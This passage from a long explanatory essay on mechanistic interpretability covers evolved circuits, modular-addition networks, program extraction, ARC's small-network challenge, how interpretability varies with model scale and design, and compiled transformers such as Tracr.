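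Even there, engineers may be able to make a network partly readable with little loss of accuracy. Rudin describes networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as its head or throat, with typical examples from the training pictures. They were about as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues had derived them from. The network does use these comparisons to reach its answer, but the layers that decide whether two throats look alike are still an ordinary neural network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that building a layer of readable concepts into a language model lowers performance slightly, and that the loss does not grow as the models get larger.

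## Can a small learned system be explained completely?

Researchers have explained a few small learned systems almost completely, but explaining them took far more human work than producing them. Other systems, some of them much smaller, still have no full explanation.

### A circuit that nobody designed

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described an electronic circuit he had produced by artificial evolution. He used a chip made of simple cells, whose functions and connections a computer could change. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock to time the tones. Each of its cells reacted within about five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasted a millisecond, 200,000 times as long.

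A computer generated 50 random 1,800-bit settings for a 10 × 10 corner of the chip. It tried each setting on the real chip, scored the result, and made the next 50 mostly by recombining and randomly altering the better ones. After 5,000 generations, the circuit seemed to work perfectly. The run took two to three weeks without human involvement, while Thompson worked on another project.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values, which is a form of ablation. He could do this to 68 of the 100 cells without affecting the circuit's behaviour. A few of the remaining 32 had no connection through which they could influence the circuit's output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. Fixing one of these cells made the circuit fail badly, although the cell's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their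 neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later explained much of this behavior, though popular accounts usually leave it a mystery. They found that the circuit measures how long its input stays high, which is 500 microseconds in each cycle of the slow tone and 50 in each cycle of the fast one. The circuit's feedback loops shut down within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, and it stays inactive until the input drops again. The output takes the right value within 200 nanoseconds of that drop. It is unclear how the circuit responds to the length of a pulse during which it was inactive.

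A clue came from one of the circuit's evolutionary ancestors, which oscillated after each pulse at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. One part of the final circuit does something similar, and the other parts convert the first moments of this oscillation into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell reproduced this conversion in a simulation and found that it relies on precise delays in the signals between the parts. The unconnected cells lie on or right beside the paths of those signals. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with those cells on the chip.

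They couldn't explain how the length of a pulse changes the way the oscillation starts. Neither the simulation nor a copy of the circuit made from separate chips reproduced this effect, so it must depend on some physical property of the original chip. They guessed that a tiny, unintended store of electric charge slowly fills or drains during the pulse. Even without a complete explanation, they came close to verifying the circuit. Every pulse resets it to the same state, so they could conclude that it was very unlikely to start malfunctioning after a long period of normal operation.

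The remaining gap comes from the physics of the chip, which the 1,800 bits don't describe. A neural network on an ordinary computer is easier to study in this respect, because its weights and design fully determine what it computes.

### Addition on a circle

The best-known attempt to explain a whole neural network concerns one that adds numbers modulo 113. Counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 60 + 70 gives 130 − 113 = 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer with about 227,000 parameters on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network learned to add nearly all the other pairs correctly too.

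They worked out from the weights and activity that the network represents each number *a* by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113, for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle. For k = 14, the number 60 sits at 156.1° and 70 sits at 242.1°. These angles add up to 398.2°, which is a full turn plus 38.2°, the position of 17.

The network adds the angles by multiplying and combining the waves, using an identity from school trigonometry:

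cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It does the same for the sine. It then scores every candidate answer c by summing cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five waves. For c = 17, a + b − c is 113, so every wave has completed a whole number of cycles and is at its peak. For other candidates, the waves partly cancel. The table shows this for three candidates, giving each wave equal weight for simplicity.

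| Wave (k) | Score for 17 | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The first wave alone would hardly distinguish 17 from 25 (its score for 25 is really 0.998), which is why the network needs several.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with the formulas they thought those parts computed. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using a single wave captured most of the activity. Replacing all 433 with their formulas increased the network's error measure by only 3% and didn't change its accuracy. The network performed much worse when they removed any one of the five waves from its output. Keeping only those five waves cut the error measure by 70%, so the parts the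 account leaves out were mostly noise.

The account also explained a puzzle about training. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on all other pairs. Much later, its accuracy on those pairs suddenly rose to nearly 100%, which is known as *grokking*. Nanda's team measured the five waves during training and found that the mechanism for addition had been growing gradually long before the jump. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering.

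This comes close to the cleaner test of the weak form of the opacity claim, because only the network's training changed. As the network got better at adding new pairs of numbers, it also became simpler to describe. But the researchers measured simplicity in terms of waves because they already knew the finished network used them. Modular addition also has an unusually neat solution, so a different task might not show the same pattern.

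### The last black box

The 2023 account described what went into the network's main layer of neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Each neuron can only add up its inputs and replace a negative total with zero, so it isn't obvious how a layer of them produces a smooth wave.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found an answer for a closely related network that adds modulo 59. Each neuron contributes something like one of the thin rectangles that students use to estimate the area under a curve. Together, the neurons approximate an integral whose exact value is the wave the network needs. The error is only 3–5%.

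Yip and colleagues also tried to prove how good the approximation was from the weights alone, without running the network on every input. They could guarantee only an upper bound on the error of 48–70%, depending on the wave. They attributed the gap between this bound and the actual error to their incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' errors cancel out. Of the 151 networks they trained, 100 fully matched their description of how each neuron's input and output waves correspond, and most of the others came close.

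Training one of these networks takes about 12 minutes on a single graphics card. Nanda's team reported that their analysis took a lot of manual effort, and other researchers then needed more than a year to explain the layer the team had left out.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers also disagree about whether similar networks all use the same method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that many networks use a method they called the Pizza, rather than the one Nanda's team had described, which they called the Clock. In the Pizza method, the network takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle, instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 + 3 and 5 + 8 both come to 1, and the midpoints of both pairs lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can get the sum from the line the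 midpoint is on.

This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoints all fall at the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles. Networks designed to rely heavily on attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input, tended to use the Clock, while the others tended to use the Pizza.

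Most of the networks Zhong's team trained used neither method in a clean form. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the share fell to between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for future study. These shares might differ for ordinary transformers, because the team varied the strength of attention and set a strict threshold for what counted as a circle. Still, the famous explanation may cover only a minority of the networks that can do this task.

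Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the distinction between the Clock and the Pizza in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published, and examined all the neurons for one wave together instead of one at a time. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the disc-shaped pattern that Zhong's team had associated with the Pizza. The result held across hundreds of newly trained networks. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong's team described it, is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

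*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already proposed a single description for all these networks. It compares the way they work to an old theorem about remainders. Someone who knows a number's remainders after division by 3, 5 and 7 can identify it among the first 105 whole numbers. In a similar way, each wave narrows down the answer until only one candidate is left.

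The dispute is partly about how much detail an explanation needs. Both sides agree that many of these networks represent numbers as points on circles and choose the answer for which the waves line up. The step in between can be ignored when predicting the answers, but it matters for predicting where a network is likely to fail, because only the Pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. It can be hard to tell from the outputs which method a network uses. Yip's team found that their Pizza network's outputs fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, because weaker waves at twice the main frequencies compensated for the trouble with opposite numbers.

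The use of waves, at least, isn't limited to transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating network that learned modular addition on pictures and, like the transformers, combined waves using trigonometric identities.

### Turning networks into programs

If explaining each network takes months, an obvious remedy is to automate the work. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS, a method that turns a trained network into a Python program. It works on recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and keep a memory of what they have read. For some tasks, the memory needs only a few states. For example, a network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit only has to remember whether to carry a one. MIPS looks for such states, works out how the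 network moves between them, and searches for a short formula that produces the same moves.

Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 simple tasks and got a working program for 32. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, solved 30 of the tasks by writing programs itself. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 failed, so the two methods solved 43 between them. MIPS doesn't learn from programs that people have written, so it could in principle recover an algorithm that nobody had thought of. The basic idea goes back at least to the 1990s, when researchers were extracting simple state machines from recurrent networks, as Barez and colleagues recount.

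*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates small trained transformers into programs in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer can compute. Other researchers had already done the reverse, compiling RASP programs into transformers. For networks trained on simple algorithms and artificial languages, the new method often recovers a short, readable program that behaves the same way as the network.

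The clearest successes involve networks that also work on inputs longer than any they saw in training. Similarly, the addition network became simpler when it stopped relying on memorised answers. On tasks like these, a network that has learned a general rule may be easier to explain than one that only does well on familiar cases, which is the opposite of what the weak form of the opacity claim predicts. But the researchers chose tasks that short programs can solve, so the method's success doesn't show whether it would work on a dog classifier.

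### Sixteen neurons

*AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC, the nonprofit behind the no-coincidence conjecture, published it as a challenge to people who hope to understand neural networks completely. ARC spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

ARC sets an unusual standard for an explanation. It must let researchers deduce an estimate of how often the network is right from its weights, without testing the network on examples. To be useful in practice, the estimate should be at least as accurate as one from random tests that use the same amount of computing.

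For full understanding, ARC also limits how much an explanation can assume. It measures, in bits, the surprising facts about the weights that the explanation takes as given. A fact that was equally likely to be true or false counts as one bit. The total, including any surprise left over in the network's actual accuracy, should not exceed the number of bits of selection that training needed to find the network. This prevents an explanation from succeeding merely by listing everything the network does.

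The smallest network that ARC discusses in detail has ten parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Its choice depends on whether

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

is positive or negative, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that take different values in six regions of possible inputs. If they were always equal, the network would never make a mistake. In four of the regions they differ, but in a way that can't change the answer. In the other two they are equal to within about one part in 2,048, which leaves a thin sliver of inputs where the network chooses wrongly. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation costs about 40 bits. ARC thinks that training probably needed about as many, and considers the network fully understood.

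Checking every region in this way soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For a network with 32 parameters that takes three numbers as input, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to shorten the work. It believes it "more-or-less" understands the result.

ARC did not fully explain a network with 432 parameters and 16 neurons that finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time. It worked out approximately what five of the neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest one, and others compute the largest number with a particular entry left out. Leaving out an entry helps to find the second-largest number. In the list 3, 9, 5, for example, 5 is the largest once 9 is left out, so it must come second. But most of the other 11 neurons have too many strong connections to separate in this way, and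 the errors in the approximations build up. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy as well as random testing does.

ARC built a network by hand that uses the same idea for all ten positions. It has 22 neurons and gets 99% of lists right. It is easier to understand and more accurate than the trained network, but larger. For the two shorter lists, ARC's handmade networks beat the trained ones without being larger. As with Wolfram's engineered arrays, a readable solution doesn't explain the messier one that training found.

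ARC's standard is stricter than the usual meaning of explanation, because an account can be short, clear and useful without giving a precise error rate. Yip's team also tried to derive guarantees from the weights, but got only loose ones for modular addition. ARC's standard is more lenient in that people don't have to be able to follow the estimate, and ARC says its approach may not be "interpretability" at all.

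Even so, the comparison with modular addition suggests that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to explain. The addition network has more than 500 times as many parameters as ARC's 16-neuron network, but researchers understand it much better, probably because its neurons repeat the same few patterns and one formula covers hundreds of them. The 16-neuron network is too small for ARC's handmade solution, so its neurons may have to share work in ways that no single formula captures. A short program could do better than either network at anything they can do, so capability can't explain why the smaller one is opaque.

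## Do larger networks get harder to interpret?

Whether larger networks are harder to interpret depends on the measure. Single neurons tend to get harder to interpret as networks improve, in both vision and language. By other measures, interpretability stays roughly level or increases. A network's design often matters as much as its size.

Nobody has completely explained a large network, so researchers can't judge large networks by the standard ARC applied to its tiny ones. They use a weaker measure, usually how well a person or a program can tell what one part of the network responds to.

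### Matching units to concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared vision networks by counting the concepts that their units detect. A unit here is a group of neurons that look for the same pattern at different places in a photograph. The team collected images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the places where it was most active and measured how well those places overlapped with each labelled concept:

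overlap = area in both ÷ area in either

If the unit's active region and a dog each cover 100 pixels and share 20 of them, the overlap is 20 ÷ 180, or 0.11. A unit counted as a detector if its overlap with a concept was above 0.04 across the whole collection. This threshold is low, but Bau and colleagues report that the networks ranked in the same order at other thresholds.

ResNet had detectors for the most concepts in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and AlexNet. Networks with more object detectors tended to do better at a new task, recognising what people in photographs were doing. By this measure, more capable networks tended to be easier to interpret, and GoogLeNet was easier to interpret than AlexNet, as Olah had found by eye.

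But the networks differed in other ways too. When the team tripled the number of units in AlexNet's last layer, many more concepts had detectors, although accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than networks of the same design trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene such as a kitchen contains many objects. The list of concepts was also fixed in advance, so a unit that responded to something understandable but unlisted was not counted as a detector.

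Bau and colleagues also showed that this kind of readability can change while capability stays the same. They replaced the 256 units in one layer of AlexNet with random mixtures of all 256. A later layer could undo the mixing exactly, so the network could still give the same answers, but the number of concepts with a detector dropped by 80%. In another experiment, they added batch normalization, which rescales activity during training. AlexNet's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, and its units became significantly less readable.

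### Asking people

No list of concepts covers everything a person might recognise, so *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested people directly. The study used nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time.

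The team collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 passed all the quality checks. When the examples were photographs, people picked correctly about 80% of the time for every network. No network was easier to read than GoogLeNet. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were harder to read, though most differences between networks were too small to be statistically significant. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million didn't make networks easier to read.

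The networks' accuracy at sorting photographs ranged from about 60% to 85%. When people were shown photographs as examples, how well they did was unrelated to the network's accuracy. When the examples were artificial images designed to activate a unit, people seemed to do worse on more accurate networks.

The figure of 80% overstates how interpretable all the networks are, because the two photographs were extreme cases. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with photographs that activated the units less extremely, and people's performance dropped sharply. People could often recognise the images that activated a unit most strongly without being able to predict how it would respond to others.

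The ranking of the networks is also doubtful. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range. These images reveal almost nothing about the unit, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably because the weakly activating examples let them rule out one photograph.

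In the original study, people scored 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, but relative to the new baselines, the transformer is three or four points ahead. Colin and colleagues checked only two of the nine networks this way, so the corrected order of the others is unknown.

### Eight hundred networks

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It uses a model of how people judge image similarity to pick the photograph that better matches the examples. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across individual units. The team could then compare more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimated that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars.

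GoogLeNet had the most readable units of all 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have less readable units, with a correlation of about −0.5, so accuracy accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in readability. The networks' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91. Most of the difference came from each network's least readable units, while the best units were about equally readable in all networks. Wider layers tended to have more readable units, which is expected if extra width reduces superposition.

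Zimmermann and colleagues also followed one ResNet-50 through training, which is close to the cleaner test of the weak form of the opacity claim. The average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first of 100 passes through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suspect the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which are weak clues (blue makes a fish more likely), and later replaces them with more complex ones.

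This is the most direct evidence for the weak form in vision, although it comes from one training run. It also exposes a weakness of the measure. Even before training, the network's units scored above chance, because many of them responded to colour. A high score may therefore mean only that a unit does something simple. A unit that responds to anything blue is easy to read but doesn't help much in telling a husky from an Eskimo dog.

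Other automated measures give different results. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses computed scores to estimate how clear a unit's concept looks to people. Vision transformers usually scored lower than convolutional networks, the older family that includes GoogLeNet and ResNet. Among convolutional networks, the smaller and less accurate ones usually scored lower.

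### Features instead of neurons

All these studies examine single units, so superposition may explain some of their results. Colin and colleagues avoided this by using sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers. Participants saw examples of a feature and then either clicked on the place where they expected it in a new photograph or described it in words. The team analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. On the clicking task, 50 corresponds to chance:

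| Model | What it learned from | Clicking score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 80.3 |
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 |

The four models trained without labels are newer and more accurate than ViT-B and about the same size, but their features were harder to locate and describe. Only one pair of models, ViT-S and its larger version ViT-B, allows a comparison of size alone, and people located features more accurately in the larger model.

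Six models are too few to establish Colin and colleagues' conclusion that readability is independent of capability. The correlations between readability and accuracy ranged from −0.48 to −0.60 for classifying photographs and from −0.54 to −0.77 for dividing photographs into labelled regions. They were close to zero for a third task, identifying which parts of an image belong to the same object. With six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real decline in readability.

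The best predictor of readability was whether a feature responded to a small region or to much of the scene. Its correlation with the clicking score was 0.91. DINOv3 was one of the most accurate models in the study, but its training encourages local features, and people scored almost nine points higher on it than on DINOv2. The training objective may matter more for readability than how capable the model is.

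### Neurons and features in language models

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to study the neurons of smaller models. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activity and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. A model given only this explanation then predicted the neuron's activity on other passages. The explanation's score measured how closely these predictions matched the real activity.

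OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Slightly more than 1,000 of the explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) write in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that explanation scores "plummet" as the model under study grows.

This supports the weak form of the opacity claim fairly well, since the method stayed the same while the models grew. OpenAI suggested that the cause might be the later layers, where neurons are harder to explain. Superposition is another likely cause. The researchers searched one layer for easily explained combinations of neurons, which scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's single neurons. They also found that changing the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's total input into its output, could improve the scores.

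Sparse autoencoders search for such combinations systematically. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and researchers at OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. Many of the features had clear meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. OpenAI's team also found that, with the same number of features active at once, larger models needed larger autoencoders to reproduce their activity equally well.

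Even millions of features left a lot out. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Anthropic's team found features for only about 60% of them. When OpenAI's team replaced GPT-4's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it, GPT-4 did only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Researchers could therefore name far more features than before and still miss a larger share of them. This doesn't necessarily make large models harder to understand in the sense relevant to the opacity claim. A model that stores information about more places needs more features for places, just as a larger encyclopaedia needs a longer index, but each feature needn't be any harder to interpret.

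### Circuits at 70 billion parameters

A list of features doesn't explain how a model uses them. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues looked for a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. Researchers had found one of the best-known earlier circuits in a version of GPT-2 about 600 times smaller than Chinchilla.

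The team studied how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to the right letter (A, B, C or D) on multiple-choice questions. They ran the model on one question and replaced part of its activity with activity from another question that had a different right letter. If the model then chose the other question's letter, that part mattered.

Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 *attention heads* each, which move information between positions in the text. Each layer also has a block of ordinary neurons, for 5,200 components in all. Swapping 45 of them, less than 1%, carried over most of the model's performance.

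The team had more trouble explaining what these components did. Some of the heads attend to the letter next to the right answer and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that these heads use a general feature for an item's place in a list, such as "second item". They built a much simpler version of how the heads choose a letter, using only three dimensions of the heads' activity. It worked as well as the original on questions with the usual letters. But when they relabelled the answers with random letters, such as O, E, B and P, the simpler version recovered only a third to a half of the effect. So the explanation was partly right, but the simpler version also relied on something specific to A, B, C and D.

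This study can't establish a trend, because smaller models have no such circuit to compare. On questions with four options, the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Chinchilla chose the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. Lieberum and colleagues also did not address the harder question of how Chinchilla knows which answer is right. But they showed that the tools for finding important components still worked on a much larger model.

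In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a more detailed method called circuit tracing and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced part of the model with a more readable approximation and traced which features influenced one another as it produced a particular answer. They reported that this gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This rate is for one model on prompts the researchers chose, so it doesn't show whether the method would have worked more often on a smaller model.

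### Pythia and Qwen

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) cites Anthropic's work as finding that circuits in larger models are denser and harder to isolate, but argues that the design of a model's attention matters more than its size. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 160 million to 7 billion parameters.

The models did three tasks. In the names task, they read that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave someone a mango, and had to answer "Mary". In the induction task, they saw a random sequence in which one item followed another, and had to predict the second item when the first appeared again. The facts task asked for simple facts, such as the capital of France. Venkatesh switched off attention heads one by one, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance:

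| Model | Total heads | Names | Induction | Facts this model knew | Facts the whole family knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | Couldn't do the task | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Qwen2.5-7B is five times larger than Pythia-1.4B but depends on fewer heads in every task. Venkatesh's explanation is that groups of six or seven heads in Qwen2.5 share "keys", which help determine where a head looks, and "values", which determine what it copies. Each head in Pythia has its own keys and values. Sharing could create bottlenecks that make a circuit easier to find.

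In the Pythia models, the trend depends on whether one measures the number of attention heads a task needs or their share of the model's total. Induction needed 22 heads in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 28 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, so Venkatesh concluded that the circuit became more spread out. But the larger model has far more heads, so the share fell from 5.7% to 2.7%. For facts that all three Pythia models knew, the smallest model had to lose 94% of its heads before it failed to recall them, while the largest had to lose only 9%.

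The comparison has several weaknesses. Venkatesh points out that the two families also differ in their training data, training methods and way of splitting text into pieces, so the design of attention may not be the cause. The number of heads can also depend heavily on the questions. Pythia-6.9B needed 4 heads on one set of facts and 93 on another. For factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Venkatesh gives the number of heads needed to cause the damage as eight in one passage and one in the table. If one is correct, the head counts don't show the change Venkatesh argues for, in which factual recall collapses to a single bottleneck somewhere between 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters.

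A task can depend on an attention head without anyone understanding what that head does. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important heads for both names and facts are in the first layer, which all later layers depend on. Switching off that layer's heads cut factual accuracy by 97% and 93%. These heads may do general processing that many tasks need, in which case their importance doesn't explain how the models handle names or facts.

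Venkatesh checked that switching off a random head in the middle layers caused no damage, but it would be more informative to check whether switching off the critical head also ruins unrelated tasks. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a single attention head, like a single neuron, can have several meanings. Counting heads therefore measures how concentrated a task is, and only indirectly how well people could explain it.

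### Does scale bring order?

Some kinds of structure seem to become clearer in larger models. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that large enough language models represent the truth of simple factual statements along a straight line, with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other. By shifting a model's activity along such a line, the researchers could make it treat a false statement as true. The model therefore uses this information, which is easier to find in a large model than in a small one. But the line doesn't explain how the model works out that a statement is true.

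Different models may also represent the world more similarly as they improve. Minyoung Huh and colleagues called this the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024, and Barez and colleagues discuss it among the core hypotheses of the field. Huh's team found that more capable vision models were more similar to one another in which images they represented as alike. Better language models also had representations more similar to those of vision models, even though they had learned from text. If this trend continued, researchers could reuse much of what they learned from one model when studying the next.

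Later work has weakened the case. In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that produced the same picture. Those trained conventionally were much more tangled inside than those found by an open-ended evolutionary search, so identical behaviour doesn't guarantee similar representations. In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued that the usual similarity scores rise simply because networks get wider or deeper. After they corrected for this, most of the overall convergence disappeared, though different models still tended to place the same items close together.

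Convergence would help people only if models converged on something people find natural. In Colin and colleagues' study, features were more readable in models that grouped things into the same broad categories as people, with a correlation of 0.84 on the clicking task. Agreement with people about fine visual detail had no clear relation to readability. The newer models were generally more accurate than those trained on labels, but their features were no easier to read. Colin and colleagues speculate that such models may get some of their ability from "superhuman" features, which work well but mean little to a person.

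### How the three predictions fare

| Measure | As models get larger or more capable | Other possible causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of concepts with a detector | Rises | Wider layers, different training images |
| People's predictions about units in nine vision networks | Hold steady | Different chance levels |
| Automated predictions about units in 835 vision networks | Fall | Mixed designs; simple units score highly |
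| People's understanding of features in six vision transformers | Possibly falls | Too few models, different training |
| Scores for GPT-4's explanations of neurons | Fall | Superposition, more layers |
| Autoencoder size needed for equal accuracy | Rises | Larger models know more |
| Heads needed for induction in Pythia | Number rises, share falls | Only two usable models |
| Heads needed for induction in Qwen2.5 | Number rises, then holds steady | General plumbing |

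A steady fall in interpretability best describes the evidence on single neurons. It fits the scores for neurons in language models, the comparison of 835 vision networks, and the training of the ResNet-50 after the first pass through the data. The neuroscientist David Robinson expected such a fall in 1992. The evidence for a steady fall is much weaker outside single neurons.

Olah's curve can account for some of the vision results. GoogLeNet's winning entry in 2014 had an error rate close to the 5% or so that a person got after training for the same test, so it may be near the curve's human-level peak, with AlexNet on the way up and today's networks on the way down. But VGG and ResNet had detectors for more concepts than GoogLeNet, which doesn't fit a decline. The training run fits the curve even less well, because the network's units were most readable after a single pass through the data,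 when its performance was far from its best.

There is also good evidence that a network's design determines how interpretable it is. Wider layers, local features and different activation functions were all associated with better interpretability scores, and batch normalization with worse ones. Bau and colleagues' random mixtures of units removed 80% of the detected concepts without changing what the network could do. But the correlation of −0.5 between capability and interpretability, across hundreds of networks of many designs, suggests that capability, or something that usually comes with it, also has an effect.

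For language models, the evidence can't yet separate these causes. Venkatesh proposes training matched models that differ only in whether their heads share keys and values. Training them at several sizes would show how much of the difference between Pythia and Qwen2.5 comes from design and how much from scale.

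## Can a capable network be built to be readable?

Engineers can build networks that are much easier to read than ordinary ones, but nobody has built one that is readable throughout and nearly as capable as the best opaque models. If capability requires opacity, readable networks should fall further behind ordinary ones as both grow. Researchers have tried to make networks readable by compiling them from written programs, removing most of their connections, and giving them a vocabulary of named concepts. Only the last two methods have produced evidence about how the gap changes as networks grow.

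### From a program to weights

Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced the small programming language RASP in 2021. Some of its operations correspond to a transformer's attention heads and others to its blocks of neurons. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) explains that a RASP program starts with two sequences, the pieces of text (tokens) and their positions, and works by pairing and mapping them. This program counts how often each letter occurs in a word:

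`same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)`

`count = selector_width(same)`

The first line pairs each letter with every position that holds the same letter, and the second counts the pairs. For "banana", the program returns 1, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3.

*Tracr* (2023), by David Lindner and colleagues, introduced a compiler that turns such programs into the weights of a transformer. An attention head can only take averages, so to count matching letters, the compiler puts a marker at the start of the input and makes the head spread its attention equally over the marker and the matches. The marker's share shrinks as the number of matches grows. A block of neurons then acts as a lookup table that turns this share into a count.

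| Letter | Matching positions | Marker's share of attention | Count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a | 2, 4, 6 | 1/4 | 3 |
| n | 3, 5 | 1/3 | 2 |

Every weight in this network has a known purpose, so the network is as transparent as ordinary software. The weights are also regular enough for another network to translate them back into code. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to recover the RASP source from the weights, and more than 70% of the programs it wrote did the same thing as the originals.

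Lindner's team built the compiler to test interpretability tools on networks whose workings are already known. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two collections of programs that researchers use for such tests, one with 121 programs written by GPT-4 and the other with 86. Lindner's team thought that people would probably never compile a full language model. The main obstacle is that someone has to know the program first, and nobody can write the program for telling a husky from an Eskimo dog.

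Even when people know a program for a task, training may find a different one. Weiss's team compared the attention patterns in their RASP programs with those of transformers trained on the same tasks. The patterns matched only partly for reversing a string.

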